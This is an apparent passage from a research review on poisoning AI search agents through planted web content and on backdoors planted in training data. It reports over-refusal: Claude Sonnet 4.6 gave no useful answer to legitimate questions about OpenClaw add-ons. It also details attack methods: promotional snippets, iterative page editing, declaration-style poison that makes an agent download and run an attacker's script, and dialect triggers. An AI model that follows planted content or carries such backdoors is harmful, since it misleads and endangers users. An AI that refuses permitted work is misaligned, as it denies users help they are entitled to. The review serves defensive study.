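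To keep false content off the live web, the researchers altered text after a search engine had returned it. Zhang and colleagues built a framework called GeoStorm that sits between the agent and the search engine. It adds the planted text to the agent's copy of a chosen page, but only if that page appears in the search results. Other researchers saved a set of search results and edited the saved copies. This makes models easier to compare, but it guarantees that the planted text reaches them.

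### One altered page and three research agents

Zhang and colleagues call their attack WARP (Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning). For each agent and topic, they chose the user-generated page that the agent had retrieved most often in earlier runs. They added about 13 words to the page's search snippet, the extract of about 25 words that a search engine shows under a link. The added words promoted an invented product or business.

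The overall success rate is the probability that the agent receives the altered snippet, multiplied by the probability that its report then names the invented product. For Co-STORM, this is 0.606 × 0.506, or about 31%.

| Agent | Received the altered snippet | Named the product after receiving it | Named the product, overall | Overall, with three altered pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% | 40.9% |
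| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% | 45.8% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% | 32.8% |

The agents differ partly in how they select text. Co-STORM added every altered snippet it received to the notes it uses to write its report. OmniThink keeps only the three passages closest in meaning to each section of the report, so it dropped some of the planted text.

The 38–51% rates apply only after retrieval, while the overall rates are 22–37%. The paper's abstract mistakenly presents 38–51% as a share of all generated reports. Help Net Security's *Using Reddit to manipulate AI search results is surprisingly easy* correctly states that these figures apply after retrieval, but gives no overall rate.

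Even the overall rates may be somewhat high. Co-STORM's percentages are consistent with 39 mentions in 127 runs, but there were 176 questions. If the attack had failed on the other 49, the overall rate would be about 22%.

Results also varied by topic. After receiving the altered snippet, Co-STORM named the invented brunch restaurant in 89% of reports, but the invented cryptocurrency in only 30%. STORM never named the cryptocurrency. Zhang and colleagues suggest that language models may be less likely to accept claims about an unknown cryptocurrency than about an unknown local service. For weight-loss supplements, the planted text never reached any agent, because hardly any user-generated pages recurred.

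The figures for single topics are noisy. On cancelling Comcast internet service, Co-STORM named the invented service in 41% of exposed runs in the main test, but in 72% in a separate test of text length that used planted text of about the same length. In the length test, the rate was 15% with eight words of planted text and 100% with 21 words.

The snippet test favours the attacker, because a real commenter cannot choose which 25 words of a long thread the search engine displays. Zhang and colleagues therefore also gave the agents complete Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, and added about 130 words of promotion at the end. They did this on three pages per topic. The planted text made up 0.5% to 3.9% of everything retrieved.

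After exposure, Co-STORM named the product in 52.5% of reports, STORM in 40.6% and OmniThink in 29.7%. Their overall rates were 18.8%, 30.7% and 18.3% respectively, between a third and just over half lower than with three altered snippets. Much of Co-STORM's drop came from its exposure rate falling from 66% to 36%.

After supplement forums reported planted posts, Zhang and colleagues ran another snippet test with 460 questions based on real posts from such forums. The planted text recommended a compound that does not exist. Co-STORM received the text for 99 questions and mentioned the compound in 46 of those reports, which is 46% of the runs that received the text and 10% of all runs. The questions covered more varied subjects than those in the main test, so Co-STORM was less likely to retrieve any one page.

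For commercial agents, the researchers could only count citations. Gemini Deep Research cited user-generated pages in 623 of 5,157 citations (12.1%), and OpenAI Deep Research in 3 of 748 (0.4%). Gemini therefore looks more exposed to planted comments, but an agent can read a page without citing it, so OpenAI's agent may still read user-generated pages that it doesn't cite.

### Invented brands in shopping advice

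Luo and Chen tested more models, including much newer ones, in a benchmark called FORGE. For each of 225 products, they saved ten search results and replaced the main real brand in the top three with an invented one. They then gave all ten pages to a model and asked for five recommendations. They counted the manipulation as successful if the invented brand appeared in the model's answer.

All 12 models were vulnerable. Attack success rates ranged from 13.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 73.8% for Ministral 3, a small reasoning model, and averaged 43%. When an attack succeeded, the model put the invented brand first in 57% of cases. With unaltered pages, none of the 275 answers included an invented brand.

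Larger models were not reliably safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro was fooled in 40% of cases, three times as often as Gemini 3 Flash. Some models also made up supporting evidence. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, described a fictitious screen protector as drop-tested, although none of the altered pages contained that claim.

Models recommended the invented brand most often for restaurants (82%) and least often for phones and computers (23%). To find out why, Luo and Chen asked six of the models for recommendations without giving them any web pages. The more these recommendations agreed on the real brands in a category, the less often the invented brand was recommended (a correlation of −0.65 across the 15 categories). A smaller English version of the experiment ranked categories similarly, with 87% for restaurants in San Francisco, 58% for skincare and 43% for smartphones.

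The claim in the paper's title, that one polluted page is enough, rests on a smaller test of 45 digital products and six open-weights models, which anyone can download. One altered page at the top of the results fooled the models in 2% to 27% of cases, 13% on average. At any lower position, the average was about 1% to 4%. With two altered pages the range was 7% to 49%, and with all ten altered it was 44% to 100%. Digital products were among the categories where models were hardest to fool, so one page might fool them more often in a search for restaurants.

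FORGE's main attack also removes the real brand from the page, which a commenter cannot do. Luo and Chen tried two alternatives on 75 of the products, again altering the top three pages:

| Change to the pages | Average share of answers with the invented brand | Who could make it |
|---|---|---|
| Add a promotional paragraph | 25% | Someone who can comment on all three pages |
| Replace the real brand's name | 38% | Someone who can edit existing text |
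| Replace the whole page with an invented review | 78% | Someone who can publish pages that rank highly |

Adding a paragraph most closely resembles planting a comment. Its effect ranged from 0% for GPT-5.4 to 68% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Luo and Chen also conclude that reasoning makes models more vulnerable. They tested two open-weights models with written-out reasoning on and off. Turning it off lowered the fooled rate from 57% to 39% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 80% to 72% for GLM-4.6V-Flash.

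This conclusion needs caution because, in the main test, the same two models scored only 46% and 73% on the same products with reasoning on. Compared with those scores, switching reasoning off helped by just seven and two percentage points. Longer reasoning also went with better resistance. When an open-weights model mentioned the invented brand without recommending it, its reasoning was typically about six times as long as when it recommended the brand. Brief reasoning may lead a model to consider the false evidence without going far enough to reject it.

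### A benchmark that ranks the models differently

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, with false pages inserted into the search results. The models could search again before answering. Gemini 3 Flash recommended the attacker's product most often, in 31.4% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended it.

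FORGE found nearly the reverse. Gemini 3 Flash was the most resistant model tested, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was fooled in 49.8% of cases. A model's score on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of its general resistance to planted content.

The type of false page may explain part of the difference. FORGE's main attack changes one name on an otherwise genuine page, whereas Chen and colleagues used text written by a language model. In FORGE's own comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the invented brand in 47% of cases when only the name had changed and in 24% when the whole page was invented.

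Chen and colleagues also found that agreement between sources mattered more than repetition. In tests on Gemini 3 Flash, attacks succeeded in 39% of cases with one false source, 55% with two and 77% with three, when the sources looked like different kinds of site, such as a news outlet and a forum. Adding copies of the same source barely raised the success rate. The position of the false sources in the results made no significant difference when there were three of them, whereas the position of the single page in FORGE did matter. An attacker might therefore gain more by posting once on each of three sites than by posting three times on one.

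### What better wording adds

*SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, by Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), tested how much an attacker gains by revising the planted text in response to the model's answers, which WARP and FORGE did not do. The attacker's aim was to move a real restaurant, hotel or tour operator to first place in the model's recommendations.

In SIREN, one language model edits a saved web page, and the target model answers the user's question from that page and several unaltered ones. Another model extracts the business's rank from the answer. The first model then uses that rank to write a new version of the page, up to 20 times. The other pages and their order stay the same.

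The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 with four questions each. The business came first in 12 of 124 trials (10%) on the first attempt and in 62 (50%) by the twentieth. It never came first in 160 control runs with unedited pages. When the researchers replayed the successful edits in new sessions, the business came first 94% of the time with Haiku and 58% with Sonnet.

The 50% figure is slightly inflated because 32 of the trials used only eight kinds of edit that had already done well. In the 92 trials that covered all 23 kinds, the business reached first place 40 times (43%). The experiment also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from feedback and how much from having 20 chances.

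Claims about the business worked much better than instructions to the model. Visible text that described the business as the top choice, or put it first in a list, succeeded in 10 of 12 trials, compared with 2 of 12 for visible instructions on how to rank it. Sonnet sometimes identified the instructions and named the page they came from. Chen and colleagues similarly found that hidden instructions succeeded in 0.3% of cases, compared with 25% for false agreement between sources. These results support the concern that filters for injected instructions would miss false claims.

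Specific claims also worked better than general praise. In one trial, general praise earned a tour operator only an honourable mention. Invented figures in the same style as its rivals' review scores moved it to second place. Repeating the claim across many links dropped it from the list, and going back to a few selective claims put it first. The model had attributed the figures to the operator when it ranked second, but presented them as facts when it ranked first.

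Many of these edits require control of a page's metadata, links or image descriptions, so a commenter could use only some of them. The attacker may also need access to the right model. On a question about vegan pizza, edits developed on Haiku put the restaurant first in only 17.5% of Sonnet's answers, while edits developed on Sonnet put it first in all of Haiku's. Caville and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that one business's gains may not last when several competitors optimise at once.

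### What the tests leave out

FORGE and SIREN assume that the altered page reaches the model. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with Amazon product descriptions. The researchers altered a description, reran the search, had a language model reorder the results and passed only the top five to the model that wrote the recommendations.

About a fifth of the altered descriptions dropped out at the search step. A fixed instruction at the end of a description got the product into the top three in 44% of cases when Yin and colleagues gave the description directly to the model, but in only 15% when the description had to pass through search first. Text that repeated the user's question did slightly better with the search step (53.5%) than without it (49.5%), because it matched the search more closely. A planted comment that stays on topic may therefore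 lose little effect in the search step. But the researchers used one small model, Qwen3-8B, both to reorder the results and to write the answers.

WARP includes the search step, but its agents wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Newer models could do better, although FORGE gives little reason to assume they all would. WARP also chose its target pages from each agent's own earlier runs. An outsider can do this with open-source software, but can only guess which searches a commercial product runs.

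None of these experiments attacked a closed consumer product from start to finish. FORGE and SIREN supplied web pages directly to commercial models, which bypassed any filtering in the companies' own search systems. The experiments also left out moderators, who might delete a comment before a search engine indexes it.

### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence Zhang and colleagues tested was to block eight large sites with user-generated content, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. This stops attacks through those sites but not through smaller forums. With the sites blocked, Co-STORM used 10.2 sources per question instead of 12.5, and the average quality score it received from a grading model fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They warn that the score mostly reflects how well the model writes, so it could stay high even if useful first-hand advice is lost.

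Another option is to have a language model check each snippet before the agent uses it. Checking only user-generated snippets would increase model calls by 7–11%, and checking everything would increase them by 33–61%. Zhang and colleagues estimated these increases but did not measure how many planted comments such a check would find.

Detectors based on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, scored between 0.62 and 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The planted text was more fluent than genuine comments, so a standard filter that removes unexpected text would remove genuine comments more often than planted ones.

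Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs of manipulation in the finished reports. A manipulated report was more similar to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on different questions were to each other, so the researchers conclude that this kind of output check doesn't work. But reports on the same question should be more alike anyway. The similarity between two clean reports on the same question would have been a better baseline.

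Luo and Chen tested four defences in FORGE:

| Defence | Effect on invented brands | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to distrust unfamiliar brands | Fooled rate rose from 43% to 53% | More invented brands in the answers |
| Keep only brands that the model also names without web pages | Removed 95% | Lost 68% of real recommendations |
| Keep only brands found on at least four of the ten pages | Removed 90% | Lost 63% of real recommendations |
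| Put editorial pages first and user-generated pages last | Fooled rate fell from 50% to 42% | No real recommendations filtered out |

The warning did the most harm with Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose fooled rate rose from 40% to 84%. Luo and Chen think the warning makes models focus more on the invented brand. Another possible explanation is that their measure counts any appearance of the brand in the answer, so a model that names the brand to explain leaving it out would count as fooled. They checked for such cases in the main test, but not in the answers produced with this defence.

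Chen and colleagues used a separate model to judge whether each answer actually recommended the product. Their defensive instructions lowered the attack's success rate for all three models they tried, from 31% to 25% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20% to 13% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 17% to 6% for MiniMax M2.7. These instructions were also broader, covering source quality and signs of prompt injection.

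The four-page rule works in FORGE because the attack alters only three pages; an attacker who altered four could get past it. With the threshold at three, the filter caught 2% of invented brands and still lost 49% of real recommendations. Reordering the pages corrected 219 of 1,350 answers but made 106 others wrong, because it sometimes moved an altered page to the top.

Caville and colleagues tested no defences. Yin and colleagues trained a small detector on altered descriptions from 104 searches, and it recognised all seven of their attacks, including two that ready-made detectors almost entirely missed. However, when one description in ten was altered, about 29% of the detector's alarms were false. At the same error rates, about 98% of alarms would be false if only one in 1,000 were altered.

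Caution can also make an assistant less useful. Chen and colleagues asked two models which add-ons to install for OpenClaw, a personal agent software. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer to any of ten questions, even with clean search results, and still refused every time with planted pages. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten well with clean results, but recommended the invented add-on every time with planted pages.

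*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of GEO research, warns that a strict filter against promotional text may penalise small publishers that accurately describe their own products. A lenient filter favours anyone who can produce large amounts of content.

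## Training experiments: poisoned data and backdoors in generative models

Poisoned training data changes a model's weights, whereas the planted comments in the previous section changed only the models' input. To study the effect, researchers poison a dataset, train a model on it and compare the result with a model trained on clean data.

### How a model learns a backdoor

Suppose an attacker adds 250 documents to a model's training data, and in each one random text follows a made-up word. The model is trained to predict the next token, so each of these documents makes it more likely to write random text after that word. The clean documents never contain the word, so they don't teach the model to write anything else after it.

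If the trigger were a common word, clean documents would also contain it, and their examples of what follows it would counter the attacker's. With 9,750 such clean documents, the attacker's documents would provide only 2.5% of the examples.

The success of a rare trigger should therefore depend more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the dataset. It may not, because training on other text keeps changing the same model weights and could gradually erase the backdoor. If success depends on the share, a developer who collects ten times as much clean text forces the attacker to plant ten times as many poisoned documents, but if it depends on the number, the extra text gives no protection.

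### The same 250 documents at every model size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested a harmless backdoor meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They normally used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio earlier research had found efficient, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models.

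The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The researchers measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, and counted a rise of more than 50 as noticeable garbling. By the end of training, the rise exceeded 200 in every model trained with 250 or more poisoned documents. The attack worked about equally well across model sizes, even though 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard dataset and 0.00016% of the largest model's, a share about 20 times smaller.

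Souly and colleagues then tested a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. They resumed training a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned samples switched language about equally often, whatever the share. The attack needed more poisoned samples when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of texts that a model processes before each adjustment. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour.

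Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 changed the attack success rate little. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) also found that the threshold in fine-tuning was a number of poisoned examples, about 50.

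Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because larger datasets draw on more pages that outsiders can write on, while the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs stays about the same. But they tested only a narrow set of behaviours, and more complex ones may need more examples. They did not test whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

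The poisoned share of the training data still matters for an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how far corrupted text raised a model's perplexity on clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share, Δ ≈ C × εᵃ, where ε is the share and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. They proved that the exponent a would normally be 2 if the training loss changed smoothly with the share, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, which they suggest is because rare examples carry much of the useful information in the data.

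### Whether a backdoor survives later training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining data, then trained their models in three further stages on clean data. The finished model was an agent that turns a user's request into computer commands. When the trigger appeared, it was meant to issue a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server.

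The models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and each trained on 100 billion tokens of web text. In the main experiments, 0.1% of this text was poison. That amounted to about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed.

The researchers compared two ways of writing the poison. Demonstrations were fake conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Declarations were ordinary-looking texts, such as forum answers and notes on software changes, that presented the command as the normal response to the trigger. The researchers also compared two triggers. One was a rare string of punctuation, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the company name "anthropic", which could appear in a user's own request.

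Declarations worked far better than demonstrations. In the finished 4-billion-parameter models, declarations succeeded 92.7% of the time with the file path and 10.5% with the rare string, compared with 3.2% and 0.0% for demonstrations. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training easily overwrites a learned way of replying but leaves intact something the model has learned as a fact.

The next table shows results for the declarations at different points in training. Each figure is the share of test requests for which at least one of 32 attempts contained the attacker's command, averaged over three training runs, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets.

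| Last stage completed | File path, 0.6 billion | File path, 1.7 billion | File path, 4 billion | Rare string, 0.6 billion | Rare string, 1.7 billion | Rare string, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8.0% (3.0–11.7) | 2.9% (1.8–4.8) | 30.2% (1.3–85.0) | 0.4% (0.1–1.0) | 1.1% (0.2–2.9) | 0.4% (0.2–0.7) |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 14.2% (0.2–26.7) | 55.9% (29.2–86.8) | 92.0% (83.8–97.7) | 3.1% (0.0–6.6) | 6.8% (0.4–16.0) | 13.1% (5.6–22.5) |
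| Preference training | 15.4% (0.3–29.3) | 56.0% (29.6–85.4) | 91.3% (82.5–97.1) | 3.9% (0.0–8.4) | 6.9% (0.3–16.5) | 13.8% (6.9–24.2) |
| Practice on checkable tasks | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) |

The rates mostly start low because a newly pretrained model has not yet learned the conversation format. Fine-tuning teaches it that format, and the backdoor then appears.

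Counting a case as a success if any of 32 attempts works makes sense for an attacker who gets many chances, but it produces high figures. On a single attempt, the finished 4-billion-parameter models issued the command in 50.9% of cases with the file path and 1.8% with the rare string. The ranges are also wide. For the middle-sized model with the file path, two runs that differed only in random seed had final rates of 24% and 84%.

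Models trained on clean data never produced the attacker's command, even when the trigger was present. Poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts without the trigger, and they scored as well as clean models on ordinary benchmarks.

The gap between the two triggers is harder to interpret because they were tested on different kinds of requests. The requests with a file path were about setting up software, and the published example asks for a remote setup script. For the rare string, the researchers excluded requests to download or install anything. A command that downloads a script fits a setup request much better, so the type of request may explain part of the gap.

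Hu and colleagues cite Souly and colleagues as having shown that backdoors survive later training, but Souly and colleagues did not test this. Their closest experiment continued pretraining on clean text, which slowly weakened the German-switching backdoor. In Hu and colleagues' agent experiments, preference training and task practice removed little of the backdoor behavior that fine-tuning had revealed, but those experiments used a very large amount of poisoned data. When Hu and colleagues cut the amount to 2,500 documents, ten times the number that reliably produced gibberish, the finished agent issued the command for only 1.4% of requests, even with 32 attempts at each. They trained only one such model. Neither team has shown that a few hundred documents can put a dependable, harmful backdoor into a finished assistant.

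### False beliefs and attitudes without a planted trigger

Poisoned data can also change a model's answers for every user, without a trigger. In this case, unpoisoned text on the same subject can counteract the poisoned data.

In January 2025, *Nature Medicine* published a test in which researchers planted AI-generated medical falsehoods in the Pile, a public training dataset. According to NYU Langone, the New York medical centre where they work, corrupting 0.001% of the data significantly raised the risk of harmful answers, and common medical benchmarks failed to detect the poisoned models. A tiny share of a dataset may still be a large share of its content on one narrow medical topic. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a short summary by the US health agency AHRQ, describes the attack as simulated, so the test is not evidence that anyone has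 poisoned a commercial chatbot this way.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) added short questions and answers favouring one of two rival brands, such as Citroën over Renault, to the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They then measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a text favouring the attacker's brand than to the same text with the brand names swapped. The table shows the change from a clean model of the same size, in percentage points.

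| Model size | Poisoned share of tokens | After pretraining | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

When the share of poisoned data was lower, the larger model shifted more than the smaller one. Its dataset was 20 times as large, so it also trained on 20 times as much poisoned data. This result fits the idea that the amount of poisoned data matters more than its share of the dataset.

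Fine-tuning removed most of the shift, especially in the larger models, whereas the agent backdoors grew stronger with model size. The two experiments studied different behaviours, used different data and measured success differently, so it is unclear which of these explains the contrasting results.

Directly asking a model about a planted falsehood may be a poor way to measure the harm the falsehood does. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on 1,000 false statements about each of several capitals, for example that Berlin is the capital of France. In direct tests, the models preferred the false capital 95.8–100% of the time. They then used the same models in a guessing game, in which software asked a model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities, and picked the best match from eight cards.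 The software picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on true statements.

Errors other than picking the false capital also increased. In one model, Gemma-2-9B, correct picks fell from 88.1% to 61.7%, while picks of the false capital rose by only 10.3 points. A third city can be the best match when some answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one.

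Harm also occurred in some cases where the model answered correctly when tested directly. In a test with 500 false statements per capital, the smallest model's answers switched the pick from the true capital to the false one on 63 boards. On 26 of these, the model still preferred the true capital when tested directly.

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation from Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police in New South Wales had reported legal action against 183 people, of whom 24 faced charges over deliberately lit fires. Facebook posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. After models were trained on these posts, 15 of 36 answers included the claim that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Most of these answers came from prompts that did not mention arson. The answers often repeated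 the story without the false number. The false posts made up a high share (1.76%) of a small batch of extra training text, so the test is better evidence of which parts of a falsehood models retain than of how much poisoned text an attacker would need.

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) used even higher poisoning levels, from 50% to 100%. Continued training on false claims at these levels changed more than 55% of a model's answers from correct to false. An outsider could hardly poison that much of a large web dataset.

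A dialect can also act as a trigger. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned models on examples that paired prompts in African American Vernacular English with answers based on racist stereotypes. An attacker would not need to insert this trigger into prompts, because people who use the dialect would activate it by writing as they normally do.

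In the most extreme case, 200 such examples among 15,000 clean ones raised a 1-billion-parameter model's toxicity score from 0.6 to 66.1 for prompts in the dialect, and from 0.3 to 7.4 for the same prompts in Standard American English. But the results were erratic. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the same data scored 2.4 for the dialect, compared with 5.3 without poison. With the same 200 examples among about 4,000 clean ones, the smaller model scored 23.8 and the larger one 35.1.

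Abbas and colleagues conclude that larger models are more susceptible, but the larger model had the higher score at only three of the six poisoning rates. With one score per setting, the results cannot establish whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters. The poisoned models all answered requests for racist content that the clean versions had refused, using slurs that were not in the poisoned examples.

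### How outsiders' text reaches a training set

An attacker who posts text online can't be sure that it will reach a training set. To estimate the odds for comments, Graf and colleagues followed simulated comments through an open data pipeline, starting with about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use.

| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
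| The comment survives conversion of the page to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes basic rules, such as limits on length and repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All steps together | 0.13% |

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the training set. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. An attacker who skipped such pages would need about 6,300 successful comments, which automated posting could produce.

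The filters work on whole pages, so they remove bad pages more than bad comments. Pages with their original comments passed all three filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted ones. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In a separate test, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish-type attacks but kept about two-thirds of the false claims. Advertisements did not work as a way to plant text, because their text does not appear in the plain-text version of a page.

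These odds can't simply be combined with the finding that 250 documents are enough. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them would contain about 9,400 words, whereas the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment contained 420,000 tokens. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites, so they did not measure how many comments moderators or spam filters would block. Commercial developers' filters may also differ from the open ones.

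Wikipedia is a more obvious target. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of its text. But Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open dataset whose filters Graf and colleagues used.

Attackers can also buy listed web domains, the route described at the start, to poison the captioned pictures that image generators learn from. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of the LAION-400M dataset, or about 40,000 of its 400 million pictures, would cost about $60.

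Some poisoning of image generators has been defensive. In early 2024, researchers at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a tool that lets artists alter their pictures in ways that people barely notice. A generator trained on enough altered pictures of dogs may start to draw cats when a user asks for a dog. The effect depends mainly on the share of dog pictures that are altered, so altering a small share of the whole dataset could be enough.

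### Poisoned data that developers choose to use

An attacker can avoid the web filters by offering developers a dataset they want. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied poisoned data that also raises a model's score on a benchmark, a standard test developers use to compare models. In one task, the model chose option A when the options were labelled in a particular style. In another, it classified any tweet about AI as negative. In the third, it refused harmless questions about subjects such as preventing overdoses.

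The researchers tested two models with 3 and 4 billion parameters on all three tasks, with 2% to 10% of the examples poisoned.

| What the attacker supplies and how the developer uses it | Gain on the benchmark, in points | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training data; the benchmark is unaltered | 2.3–37.3 | 92–100% |
| Benchmark questions; the developer trains on them directly | 19.4–53.2 | 87–100% |
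| Benchmark questions; the developer trains on AI-written variations | 19.2–42.8 | 94–100% |
| The same, after removing variations too close to the originals | 17.5–42.1 | 90–100% |
| Both training data and benchmark, with a shared hint to the answers | 14.8–46.8 | 82–100% |

The middle three cases require developers to train on material from the test itself, which inflates scores. Developers are not supposed to do this, although some have been accused of it. The case with an unaltered benchmark is more worrying because a careful developer could fall for it.

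Triggers made of rare tokens or invisible characters disappeared when the questions were rewritten, but triggers that were part of the meaning or format, such as the topic of AI or the style of the option labels, almost always survived. Poisoning preference data instead of example answers produced an attack success rate of at most 30%.

Wu and colleagues ran each setting once. They compared the poisoned models with models that had not trained on the supplied data, so the gains do not show that a poisoned dataset would outperform a competing clean one. They did not measure whether developers would adopt the poisoned dataset, a choice that may depend on its cost and who made it as well as its score.

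### Why the test models are small

To test poison in pretraining, researchers have to train a model from scratch, usually several times, and train a clean version for comparison. One pretraining run of the 4-billion-parameter agent took 4.5 days on 16 high-end chips. Hu and colleagues ran their lower-dose tests only once because of the cost. The largest model Souly and colleagues trained had 13 billion parameters, while NIST's example of a large model, mentioned earlier, has 520 billion.

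Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, because the attack's success rose steadily with model size. But they tested only three sizes, between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, which is a narrow range for predicting how much larger models will behave. They also did not test whether a backdoor survives the stage many developers now add between pretraining and fine-tuning, which gives extra weight to high-quality text.

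## Training experiments: false and biased feedback

The attackers in the previous section wrote the text that a model learned from. An ordinary chatbot user usually can't, because the model writes the answers and the user can only ask questions and press thumbs up or thumbs down. But developers have a reason to train on these votes, because they are free, while hired raters cost money.

A training method called KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization) suits such votes because, unlike DPO, it can use each vote on its own. It makes upvoted answers more likely and downvoted answers less likely, relative to a reference model.

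### False votes from one user

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether one person with no special access could plant false information in a model by voting. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker asks about a topic in a way that makes the model pick at random between a true answer and a false one.
2. The attacker upvotes the false answers and downvotes the true ones.
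3. The company mixes these votes with everyone else's and trains the next version of the model on them.
4. Other people ask about the topic in the ordinary way and may get the false answer.

The random choice matters because the attacker can upvote the false answer only if the model sometimes gives it, and another upvote would change little if the model always gave it. When the researchers asked models to choose at random, Qwen2.5-7B gave the false answer 47% of the time and GPT-5 43%. They did not train GPT-5.

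In the main experiments, Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, was trained with KTO. The training data contained 2,000 votes, of which 200 were false and 1,800 came from a public dataset of ordinary preferences. A program assigned the false votes, so no real users took part.

| What the false votes promoted | Model picked it from two options | Model gave it in reply to an open question |
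|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 5% before, 65% after | Model kept its original answers |
| False financial news | 34% before, 81% after | Model kept its original answers |
| Insecure code | 53% after | 60% after |

The two-option test makes the attack look stronger than it would to most users, because it shows the model the false claim and guessing alone would score 50%. With a simpler version of the attack, the model picked the invented animal 51% of the time, so the votes had brought it to about chance level but had not made it favor the false claim. Open questions about the animal or the news still got the old answer with up to 2,000 false votes. With 5,000 false votes out of 10,000, the false answer appeared in 16% of replies.

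Hillel and colleagues suggest that votes can shift a model between things it already does, such as writing safe or unsafe code, more easily than they can introduce a new concept. This agrees with the formula for preference training, in which an answer whose probability starts near zero stays rare. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the model repeated the false claims in 93% of open answers when the researchers bypassed the voting interface and recorded the claims as upvoted replies to plain questions. The attack seems to be weakest at transferring from the attacker's odd prompts to other people's ordinary ones.

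Adding honest votes did little to weaken the attack. With 100 false votes and 10,000 honest ones, the model still picked the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of false votes matters more than their share of all votes.

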